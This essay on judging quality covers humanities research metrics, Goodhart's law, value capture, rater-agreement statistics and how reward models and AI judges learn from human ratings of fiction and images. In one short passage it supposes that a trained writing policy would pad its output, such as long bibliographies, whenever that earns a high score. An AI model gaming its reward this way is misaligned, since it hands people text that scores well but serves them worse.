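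The researchers distinguished a "modern" style of research, which is international, interdisciplinary and cooperative, from a "traditional" one, in which a scholar works alone within a discipline. They didn't think either style was better, since modern research could serve society or only the scholar's career, and traditional research could be independent or just narrow. Counting international collaborations would therefore show which style a scholar uses, but not whether the work is good. It could even do harm, because these researchers associated ground-breaking ideas with the traditional style and smaller advances with the modern one.

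The team then surveyed scholars in Switzerland and at leading European universities in three rounds. The first round produced 19 criteria of quality, divided into 70 more specific aspects. In the second, 196 of 664 scholars rated each aspect from 1 to 6 according to whether a fair assessment of their own research should consider it. A criterion counted as agreed in a field if at least half of the respondents gave one of its aspects a 5 or 6 and no more than a tenth gave that aspect a 3 or less.

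Eleven criteria passed in all three fields. They included originality and rigour, which the REF also uses, but also erudition, passion, openness to other people's ideas and fostering cultural memory. Productivity and impact on society passed in none. Productivity is the easiest criterion to count, and impact made up a quarter of the marks in the 2021 REF.

In the last round, the researchers looked for something countable to stand for each aspect that had passed in at least one field. They found indicators for 23 of the 42 aspects. They give the renewal of interpretations of the past, a large part of what historians and critics do, as an example of an aspect that only peers can judge. But their list of approved indicators for art history includes a survey of students, alumni and the public for exactly that aspect, so the division between aspects with and without indicators is not clear-cut.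 Some of the indicators are also weak, such as using the number of doctoral students a scholar has to measure the ability to arouse passion for research.

When the team asked scholars to rate the indicators, only 133 replied. By the same test of agreement, 10 of 86 indicators passed in German literature, 16 of 74 in art history and just 1 of 85 in English literature. Yet at least half of the scholars gave mild approval or better to more than nine in ten of the indicators, and most of those that failed did so because a substantial minority objected. But 88% of the scholars in German literature, 89% in art history and 66% in English literature rejected the idea that experts could evaluate them properly from the numbers alone.

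A response rate of 20% could introduce considerable bias, since people with strong views about metrics may be more likely to answer. But the finding about indicators does not depend on who replied to the last round. The researchers had searched the literature and asked scholars for suggestions, and still found no indicators for almost half of what people in these fields had agreed was important.

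### When people work towards the number

Metrics do damage by leaving things out, and also because people react to scores. In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens used the word "commensuration" for comparing different things by a common metric. When an institution does this, it turns differences of kind into differences of amount. A critical edition and a theoretical essay serve readers in different ways, but once each has three stars, a manager can add up their scores or treat one as a substitute for the other. Espeland and Stevens pointed out that institutions can impose a common unit of value without settling whether one exists.

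*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) gives the example of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. According to their study, some schools used to concentrate on academic research and others on corporate practice or on serving poor communities. Then the magazine *US News & World Report* ranked them all by one formula. A school that kept an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost applicants and donations, so most schools gave theirs up.

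Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In 1975 he wrote about attempts to steer the economy by controlling the money supply, and observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

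The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in 1976, but he also worried about the activity being measured. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Art historians approved the number of sources in a scholar's publications as one indicator of rich experience with sources. While nobody is counting, a long bibliography probably does go with wide reading. If promotion depended on the count, anyone could add fifty titles in an afternoon. Goodhart's point is that a committee would then learn much less from the number than before. Campbell's is that the bibliographies would also get worse, because readers would have to find the useful titles among the padding.

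Nguyen's value capture happens when someone has values that are rich or still forming, an institution offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and the person starts making decisions by the simpler version without noticing the change. A scholar who knowingly pads a bibliography has not been captured in this sense. Using a number as a rough guide isn't capture either, as long as the person checks it now and then against what they care about. People can be captured without renouncing their ideals. An academic may sincerely say that she values understanding, but she has been captured if she judges which of her papers succeeded by their citations and then writes more papers like those.

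Nguyen doubts that a better number exists, for a reason he takes from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. It was a good measure of what land was worth to the people living on it, but only local people could apply it. Distant officials needed acres. Large institutions likewise need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere to people who know little about each case, and such numbers leave out local knowledge.

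Letting scholars write the criteria, as Ochsner and colleagues recommend, helps only partly. In a slightly fictionalised account, Nguyen describes how humanities staff at his university agreed on goals to defend their departments, with no outsider imposing the targets. He wanted to include creative work, but nobody knew how to track it over the years, so they settled on 5% more posts and a more diverse faculty.

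### Have scholars changed what they write?

There is good evidence that institutions respond to scores, but much less that humanities scholars write differently because of them. In 2011 Australia's research minister abandoned an official ranking of journals after finding that university managers were setting targets for staff to publish in the top two grades. The law schools changed too, although some of their administrators may have had no choice and still valued the same things as before.

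Evidence on how researchers respond to metrics comes mostly from outside the humanities. Linda Butler reported in 2003 that when Australia began to fund universities partly by their number of publications, output grew most in journals with low citation impact. In 2017 Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues reanalysed the case and concluded that quality had also risen. From 2011, Italy made careers depend on bibliometric thresholds. Alberto Baccini and colleagues found in 2019 that the share of citations to Italian research that came from within Italy then rose more than in comparable countries. They think researchers were strategically citing themselves and their friends. That seems likely, but motives can't be established from national figures.

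The evidence from the humanities is personal testimony. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which Nguyen recalls entering philosophy to think about the meaning of life and becoming obsessed with journal rankings. Prestigious journals mostly wanted small technical moves, so he wrote those, and they bored him. This is one man's memory, and it illustrates his own theory. One scholar in the Swiss survey complained that constant evaluation was making visionary people who publish little ever rarer, but that is only an impression.

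The scholarly book has survived research assessment, which many people expected to kill it. A 2015 report by Geoffrey Crossick for the English funding council found that four large publishers had roughly doubled their output of monographs in a decade. That count doesn't show whether the books were any good, or whether their authors would have taken longer and written better ones without assessment.

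### The case for numbers

Metrics replaced a system in which a few senior professors decided who got a post. They could favour their own students, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they had chosen out of loyalty or on merit. Italy brought in its thresholds partly to curb this patronage. A young scholar without connections may prefer a crude count of publications to a confidential letter from someone who dislikes her subject.

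Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) also supports this defence, though it is often read as an attack on quantification. Porter found that officials adopted strict numerical rules mainly when powerful outsiders distrusted them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, developed its cost–benefit analysis while railways, utilities and rival agencies were challenging its dams. French state engineers, whose elite status protected them, could rely more on their own discretion. Numbers give outsiders a way to check experts' decisions, and experts sometimes object to numbers for that reason.

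Nguyen accepts much of this. In *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his 2026 book of the same name, he describes how New York's police began counting arrests and closed cases. At first the figures exposed corruption and bias. Then officers learned to discourage people from reporting crimes that would be hard to solve. He admits that he got the story from the television series *The Wire*, so it is an illustration rather than evidence. He also thinks shared targets are worth their drawbacks where everyone counts the same thing in the same way, as with deaths or vaccinations.

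Insight is different, but the defence still has some force in the humanities. A publication count can show that a well-connected professor has published nothing for fifteen years. It is much less useful for deciding which of two good books is better, which is the decision panels spend their effort on.

### Where training differs

Reward models have the same trouble with things nobody recorded. *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (University of Utah, 2026) gives the example of software that predicts student success from graduation rates and so misses any growth in curiosity. Goodhart's law also applies. If long bibliographies earned high scores in training, the policy would produce them.

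Scholars, however, can resist metrics. The journal editors publicly opposed the European index, and the association of German historians rejected a national research rating. Nguyen eventually stopped chasing journal rankings and went back to questions that interested him. He points out that people who ignore their targets at work may lose their jobs. But a scholar can publish enough articles to satisfy the department and spend the rest of their time on a book that will take ten years.

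Training optimizes a policy only for its score, and nothing limits this except the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

So value capture describes the developers better than the policy, because the training objective contains no richer values for the score to displace. The developers can treat the reward as a rough guide, stop regularly to read the stories, and change the reward model if the stories are getting worse. Or they can start to assume that a rising score means better writing. If they notice in time, they can at least return to a saved copy of the policy and train it with a different score, whereas Nguyen can't get back the ten years he spent on journal rankings.

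## How far do qualified readers agree?

Like the five imaginary readers who gave the short story scores from 2 to 5, real editors, reviewers and poets disagree, and a reward model can learn only from their verdicts. Researchers have measured this disagreement for decades, though more often with journal articles than with fiction.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two editors read the same 100 manuscripts and each accept 20. They give the same verdict on 80, which sounds like close agreement.

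| | Editor B accepts | Editor B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A accepts | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Editor A rejects | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

But two people who reject most of what they read will often agree by accident. If each editor had drawn 20 manuscripts out of a hat, they would on average both have accepted 4 (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%) and both have rejected 64 (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%). Chance alone would therefore give 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

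kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. An author would probably find a kappa of 0.375 a fairer summary than 80% agreement, since editor B rejected half the manuscripts that editor A accepted.

Kappa depends on how often the judges say yes. If each editor had accepted 50 manuscripts and they had again agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. Comparing kappas from journals with very different acceptance rates is therefore risky. In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch suggested calling values up to 0.20 "slight" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". Researchers still use these labels, although Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

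For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the works:

intraclass correlation = variance between works / (variance between works + variance between ratings of the same work)

If the variance between works is 1 and the variance between ratings of the same work is 2, the intraclass correlation is 1/3. In this version, a judge who marks every work harshly lowers the figure. Another version excludes differences in overall severity and measures only how closely judges agree on the differences between works.

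The intraclass correlation also depends on which works the judges receive. If an assistant removes the weakest manuscripts, so that the variance between works falls from 1 to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.5/2.5, or 0.2, even though the judges behave exactly as before. People who agree well about a mixed pile may therefore agree poorly about a shortlist. The same problem should arise in training once a policy writes several competent drafts for each prompt.

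### Stories and manuscripts

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) measured how far experts agree about short stories. They adapted the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, which psychologists use to assess a person's creativity, into 14 yes-or-no tests of a finished story's fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten creative writers applied these tests to 48 stories of about 1,400 words, 12 by professional authors and 36 by AI models of the time. Three of the writers evaluated each story, which produced just over 2,000 verdicts.

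The experts' average kappa over the 14 tests, using a version of the statistic for more than two judges, was 0.41, at the very bottom of the "moderate" band. On several of the narrative tests, kappa was only about 0.27 to 0.39. The mix of stories probably raised agreement, because the professional stories passed between three and ten times as many tests as the AI stories. The experts might well have agreed less about the 12 professional stories alone.

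Academic reviewers usually agree only weakly. In 2010 Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel combined 48 studies of journal peer review, covering more than 19,000 manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17 and the mean intraclass correlation was 0.34. Studies with more manuscripts tended to find less agreement, so some of the high agreement found in small studies was probably luck.

The two means could describe the same reviewers, even though they look inconsistent. Suppose two reviewers' private scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.34, and each reviewer recommends the half of the manuscripts they scored higher. They will then agree on about 61% of their recommendations, which gives a kappa of only 0.22. The kappa is lower than the correlation because a yes-or-no recommendation turns a small difference in scores near the cutoff into a full disagreement.

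Agreement can be low even when reviewers are competent. An editor may deliberately send an article on wartime letters to a historian of the period and a statistician. If the historian admires the archival work and the statistician finds a fatal error in the tables, the editor learns something useful from their disagreement. But an editor who averages their two scores, as one would to train a reward model, loses that information.

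Agreement also varies with which quality people are judging. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that people agree moderately or well on 76% of the concepts that language models struggled to convey to one another in words.

### Why panels look more reliable than their members

Psychologists who study creativity often report much higher agreement. Many use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. A researcher gives a set of poems, stories or collages to several experts in the field, who rate their creativity independently. The experts receive no criteria or training and rely on their own sense of what is creative. The researcher then averages their ratings. The idea is that experts' combined opinion is the best available measure of creativity in their field, which is close to Hume's joint verdict of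 qualified judges.

The high reliability usually belongs to the panel's mean, not to its members. Averaging cancels some of the judges' individual departures from their common view, so the mean is steadier than any one rating. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k judges when the reliability of a single judge is r:

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.34, the figure from peer review, the mean of three judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.61, the mean of five has 0.72 and the mean of ten has 0.84. If two panels of five rated the same works, their mean ratings would therefore correlate at about 0.72, but the ratings of any two individual judges would still correlate at only 0.34. A panel of ten can have a reliability of 0.84 even if its members agree no better than journal reviewers do.

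This is usually good enough for Amabile's purpose. A psychologist testing whether an exercise makes children's stories more creative needs a steady average for each group of children, but doesn't need the judges to agree on each story.

A steady average is less useful for predicting one reader's opinion. Under the formula's assumptions, even the mean rating from unlimited judges would correlate with a single judge's ratings at only the square root of 0.34, or about 0.58. A reward model that predicted average opinion perfectly would therefore still often be wrong about what an individual reader thinks of a story.

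The formula also assumes that judges depart from their common view independently. Ten graduates of the same writing programme might all dislike adverbs because the same teacher told them to. Their average ratings would be very stable, but ten critics from another country might produce equally stable averages that ranked the stories differently. High reliability shows that similar judges would give similar ratings, but it doesn't show that those ratings are right.

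### Trained readers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) found in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* that different groups favour different prose. They preregistered their study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Graduates of leading American creative writing programmes and several AI models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The readers were 28 people with the same kind of training as the human writers and 516 college-educated members of the public. They saw one human excerpt and one AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one.

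For some excerpts, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro only instructions and examples. For others, they fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of the author it had to imitate. The table shows the results for writing quality.

| AI text | Readers | Odds ratio | Share of choices for the AI text | Kappa within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
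| Prompted | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds ratio divides the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one, so a value above 1 favours the AI text and a value below 1 favours the human text. Because readers had to choose one or the other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, and reading it as plain odds exaggerates the preference. For example, 0.13 looks like odds of nearly eight to one against the prompted AI text, but it corresponds to trained readers choosing that text about 27% of the time.

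Trained readers clearly rejected the prompted AI prose, while general readers mildly preferred it. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned prose, general readers by a wider margin. Training a reward model on the general readers' choices would have taught it to favour prompted prose that most trained readers thought worse.

A group can have a clear average preference even when its members hardly agree about individual pairs. A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers chose the same excerpt only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Yet as a group they leaned towards the AI text, and with hundreds of readers this lean was very unlikely to be due to chance. By contrast, trained readers' choices were split 58 to 42 when the AI text was fine-tuned, but they largely agreed on which excerpt to choose in each pair.

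Trained readers seem to have disliked particular habits of the prompted models. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the more likely it rated a prompted excerpt to be AI-written, the less often trained readers chose it. General readers didn't mind those habits. Clichés and other measurable features of style explained about 16% of the link between detection and trained readers' choices, so most of what trained readers noticed remains unidentified.

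Hume would probably have trusted the trained readers, who had practice in making comparisons. A sceptic could point out that they had also written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own, and that they may have learned the same house style. The study can't show which explanation is right. But both groups preferred the fine-tuned prose, which suggests that much of the original split came from the habits of prompted models rather than from irreconcilable ideas of good writing. Those models are old, so the study is better evidence about readers than about what AI can write now.

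Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found that the public also leaned towards AI prose. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader that a person or an AI had written the story, and some of these labels were false. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. Ratings were also about 3% higher when readers thought a person had written the story.

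Another 905 people tried to tell which of two stories a person had written and which ChatGPT had. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in another, so in the first they tended to mistake ChatGPT's story for the human one. In *Bot or not*, an earlier version of the study, people who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

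Many readers took part, but six stories are too few to show that ChatGPT's fiction is generally more popular than human fiction. Because each person in the main experiment rated only one story, the ratings also can't show whether any two readers would have ranked the six in the same order.

The effect of the labels is more informative about ratings in general, because the text was the same under both. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants, in which readers rated poems and stories lower when they believed a machine had written them. Il Foglio calls this kind of reaction an aesthetic prejudice. Walton's argument suggests a more sympathetic view, since he thought an artist's intentions help determine how we should see a work. On either view, developers who collect ratings under such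 labels and then train on the text alone will attribute the label's effect to the prose.

### Why two readers give different scores

Suppose one reader gives a story 2 and another gives it 5. One of them may have been careless, or may have had no settled opinion and might answer differently tomorrow. Their tastes may differ, or they may have understood "quality" differently. Kappa is the same in all of these cases, though the remedies differ. Developers should discard careless ratings, but they have good reason to keep differences of taste, perhaps with a reward model that can represent more than one opinion. If readers interpreted the question differently, developers need to write a better one.

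Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that this person saw the answer as balanced once and evasive the other time.

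The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases had no real preference behind the scores, and that in 14 others people had constructed a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a genuine opinion that was still forming. These proportions apply only to ratings that the researchers had already picked out as inconsistent. The classification also relies heavily on content, because they define a rating as having no preference behind it when the content gives no basis for one. Inconsistent ratings of greetings therefore end up in that category almost automatically.

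A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains judgements of how harmful it would be for a chatbot to comply with various requests. When the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rewording of it.

The less consistent annotators also tended to rate requests as less harmful. Averaging partly cancels out random inconsistency, but not a shared tendency like this one. Removing these annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale may partly explain the link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings, because someone who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing such annotators would produce a better reward model.

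Carelessness could also explain the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that annotators who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently were still inconsistent elsewhere, and that the inconsistency depended on wording and content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but the checks don't rule it out in any particular case, because someone can pass an attention check and then score a greeting without thinking.

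These datasets contain no short stories. A story gives readers much more to have an opinion about than a greeting does, so they probably have a preference more often. But a long and ambiguous story also gives them more considerations that might occur to them one day and not another.

Researchers could distinguish lasting disagreement between editors from inconsistency in each editor's ratings by asking the same editors to rate the same stories twice, several weeks apart. Suppose that, after allowing for differences in severity, two editors' ratings correlate at 0.34, while one editor's first and second ratings correlate at 0.60. On a simple model, 34% of the variation then reflects views that the editors share. Another 26%, the difference between the two correlations, reflects each editor's own stable views. The remaining 40% changes from one occasion to the next, through carelessness or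 unstable preferences.

If the second correlation were 0.90 instead, the stable personal part would be 56% and the changeable part only 10%. The editors would disagree with each other as much as before, but averaging their ratings would now remove mostly considered opinions rather than mostly noise. The method has limits, since editors may remember their earlier scores or change their minds for good reasons on a second reading.

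Repeated ratings need other evidence beside them to separate all four sources of disagreement.

| Source of disagreement | What happens when the reader rates the work again | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The score changes, even for clearly good or bad work | Failed attention checks, implausibly short reading times |
| Unstable preference | The score changes, mostly for work that a careful reader could see in more than one way | The score shifts with the wording of the question or the order of the works |
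| Different taste | The score stays much the same | The difference predicts what the readers choose to read, and survives a shared definition |
| Different construct | The score stays much the same | The readers explain the question differently, and a shared definition brings their scores together |

Differences in taste and differences in how annotators understand the construct are the hardest sources of disagreement to separate, because both produce stable scores. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could rate consistently and still disagree with the others. To tell the two apart, researchers can interview annotators about how they understood the question, or test whether groups who agree about most works differ on one kind of work.

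They can also replace a broad question with narrower ones. In the study of trained and general readers, researchers asked separately about writing quality and how well an excerpt captured the author's style. General readers preferred the prompted AI text for quality but had no significant preference for style. A single question about which excerpt was better would have mixed the two judgements.

If one reader finds a story's ending sentimental and another thinks it is the best part, each could say whether the ending moved them and whether it was skilfully written. If only one of them was moved, their tastes differ. If both found it moving but clumsy, they may have been answering different questions, with one judging "quality" only by feeling and the other only by craft.

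The line between taste and construct is not sharp, because a reader's idea of what makes fiction good can be part of their taste. A reader who thinks a good story should disturb people has not misunderstood the word "quality". Guidelines that required this reader to reward comforting stories equally would probably raise kappa, but by making the reader set aside a considered opinion about fiction.

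## What do reward models and AI judges learn from these judgements?

A reward model learns whatever predicts its labels, so it matters who supplied them and what those people were asked. In image generation, for example, developers had people rate how much they liked one picture at a time, trained a model on those ratings, and used its scores to choose which pictures an image generator would learn from.

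### A score for pictures

LAION is a non-profit that collects links to captioned images on the web for training AI. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a model that predicts people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" OpenAI's CLIP first turns each image into a list of numbers that represent its content. The predictor then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Some more complicated versions predicted the ratings slightly better, but Christoph Schuhmann, the German schoolteacher who founded LAION, kept the simple one because he liked its ranking of LAION's images best.

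Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings to three sources.

| Source | Images | Who rated them | Mean ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photography contest site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
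| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

These people were not all answering the same question. Contest members judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, and photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores whatever their merits. The compilers of the contest data kept every vote and noticed that photographs which divided the voters were often unconventional. LAION trained its predictor on the average scores, which don't show how much the voters disagreed.

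The predictor was then used to select training images. About 2.37 billion of LAION's images had English captions, and roughly 600 million of those, a quarter, had predicted scores of 5 or more. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on these images. Other researchers have used a set of about 625,000 images with predicted scores of at least 6.5.

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on two art collections to find out what it rewards. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, both French painters of realistic city scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 107 by Andy Warhol. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 177 reached 6.5, and none of those showed African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian art. Among LAION's images, captions that mentioned women were more common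 above 6.5 than below, while captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were rarer. The researchers conclude that the predictor reproduces the imperial and male gaze of Western art history.

The medium probably explains part of the museum result. No Greek or Roman object or suit of armour reached 6.5 either, perhaps because a museum's photograph of a vase looks nothing like a prize-winning landscape. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. But a filter removes low-scoring images whatever the reason for their scores. The median Greek or Roman object scored 4.29 and the median abstract painting 4.94, so a cut-off of 5 would remove more than half of each. *The Computational Approach To Aesthetics* (Itävuori, 2025) proposes experiments that museums could use to show that Stable Diffusion's training included photographs of their collections.

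The predictor may well estimate accurately what photography enthusiasts would have said in about 2010, but it was a mistake to treat its estimates as a measure of aesthetic quality in general.

### Votes on Reddit

For fiction, the largest supply of free judgements is Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where members post a premise, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) turned these votes into comparisons between pairs of stories. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals. An older story has had more time to collect votes, so they used a pair only if the more popular story was the newer one. Even then, the more popular story was longer in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length gave no advantage. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards for testing.

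This care improved the reward models. A small one trained without the correction for length stopped improving at 70% accuracy and mostly chose the longer story. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model picks the story that got more votes, so guessing gives 50%. With the full selection, the best reward models reached 78%. One was a standard model that scores each story separately, and another read both stories and answered "A" or "B". The best AI judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and small open models reached 58% to 60%.

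All of these figures are about predicting votes. Three of the six prompts that the team tried on AI judges asked which story would get more upvotes, not which was better. The team also looked for features associated with winning. Stories with inner reflection, wit or commentary on themselves tended to win. A sustained first-person voice was linked to losing more strongly than any feature on the list was linked to winning. That is useful to someone who wants upvotes, but it doesn't show that writing in the first person makes a story worse.

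Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also depend on humour, timing and the author's reputation, so they tested the reward model with new readers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and 46 crowd workers compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. The workers preferred the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The researchers see this as confirmation that the reward model works on new stories, but the margin is small for a comparison between the first and last of 64.

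### Pairs without obvious mistakes

Standard reward models did much worse on WritingPreferenceBench, a test from *Beyond Correctness* (2026). Researchers at ByteDance and several universities had 20 AI models write poems, scripts, stories, advertisements and other texts in English and Chinese, then removed those with serious grammatical or factual errors. Eleven trained evaluators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant fit to publish. The team kept 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text, the scores differed by a point or more, and the lengths were not too different.

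Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and 14 untrained AI judges averaged 53.9%, both close to guessing. The researchers conclude that reward models have mostly learned to detect errors.

The contrast with LitBench's 78% comes largely from training. Fein and colleagues trained their models on Reddit votes and tested them on more Reddit votes. The four models tested on WritingPreferenceBench were ready-made and had never been trained on its evaluators' judgements, and Nvidia had built one of them for mathematics. A standard reward model can learn one group's preferences from tens of thousands of examples, but a general-purpose one won't already have learned them.

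Training can't explain the whole difference, because untrained AI judges also did worse. DeepSeek-R1 got 71% on LitBench and 49% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench, and OpenAI's o4-mini got 70% and 57%. The lack of errors in WritingPreferenceBench's texts may be one reason, but probably not the main one, since Fein and colleagues read 50 LitBench pairs and found that mistakes seldom explained why a story lost. A likelier reason is that competent texts by AI models differ less from one another than stories by Reddit users do. Trained human evaluators may also have different tastes from Reddit's readers.

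Some results in *Beyond Correctness* need caution. Two of the four standard reward models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. *Beyond Correctness* also stresses how unstable the models are across genres, with scores from 18.2% to 81.8% on Chinese poetry. But nearly all of those scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the test may have had only eleven pairs. In that case, the lowest score represents two right answers and the highest represents nine.

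### Does it help to write reasons first?

*Beyond Correctness* reports 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose, but only one of the three it tested scored that high, and only in English. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. One of those two is the same size and from the same family as the top scorer but started from a different base model, and it scored 25 points lower in English. Reasoning alone can't explain that gap, since both models reason. Among untrained judges, reasoning made no difference. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't, had the best score at 68.7%.

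On LitBench, written reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. The models that wrote out their reasoning had learned to do so by imitating explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote for verdicts it had not made.

Two later results suggest that the method of training matters more than the reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which also uses Reddit votes, reports that judges trained to reason before answering were more accurate than those trained to answer at once. Imitating written reasoning improved accuracy less than reinforcement learning did, though the order reversed when these judges supplied the reward for training a writer. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a reward model that writes a critique before it chooses, against about 78% for standard ones. This fits the earlier result with screenwriters' verdicts, where a model that explained its choices beat one that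 only gave scores.

### Learning from editors

Professional edits can also serve as labels. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had revised, and assumed that each revision was better than the original. They trained their Writing Quality Reward Model on 1,000 of these pairs and on quality scores for both versions.

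They tested it on five sets of comparisons, and Fein and colleagues later ran their vote-trained model on the same sets. The last column shows results for the AI detector Pangram.

| What the pairs compare | Who judged | Trained on votes | Trained on edits | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text and AI text | Experts | 50.2% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 47.8% | 72.6% | 56.5% |
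| Short stories, some human and some AI | Experts | 47.2% | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| Acclaimed authors and students imitating them | Experts | 66.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| AI answers from a public voting site | Crowd | 53.8% | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The edit-trained model averages 74.3% over the five sets, but the first row inflates that average. Experts nearly always preferred the human text there, so a model could get a perfect score by recognising AI prose, as the detector did. GPT-4o chose the AI text more than nine times in ten on that row, for a score of 7.5%.

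The vote-trained model predicted Reddit votes well, but it did little better than chance on every row except the fourth, where both excerpts were by human writers. Both models got about 67% on those pairs, even though they had learned from different people and different kinds of text. Perhaps they had picked up something about prose that both Reddit readers and professionals value, though the set has only about 300 pairs.

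The model's scores predict writers' preferences well only when the gap between them is large. Nine professional writers ranked drafts and edited versions without seeing the scores. When two texts were within half a point of each other, on a scale of 1 to 10, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one 55% of the time. When the gap was more than three points, this rose to 80%. Because small gaps carry so little information, it is a problem that some training methods magnify them by dividing by the standard deviation.

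Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a second version of the model to recognise very good human writing. They gave every paragraph by five award-winning authors a 10, and every paragraph by writing students who had published in prestigious magazines a 7.5. Nobody rated the paragraphs themselves. Even a great novel contains many ordinary paragraphs, such as those that get a character across a room, and the model was trained to give these a 10 too.

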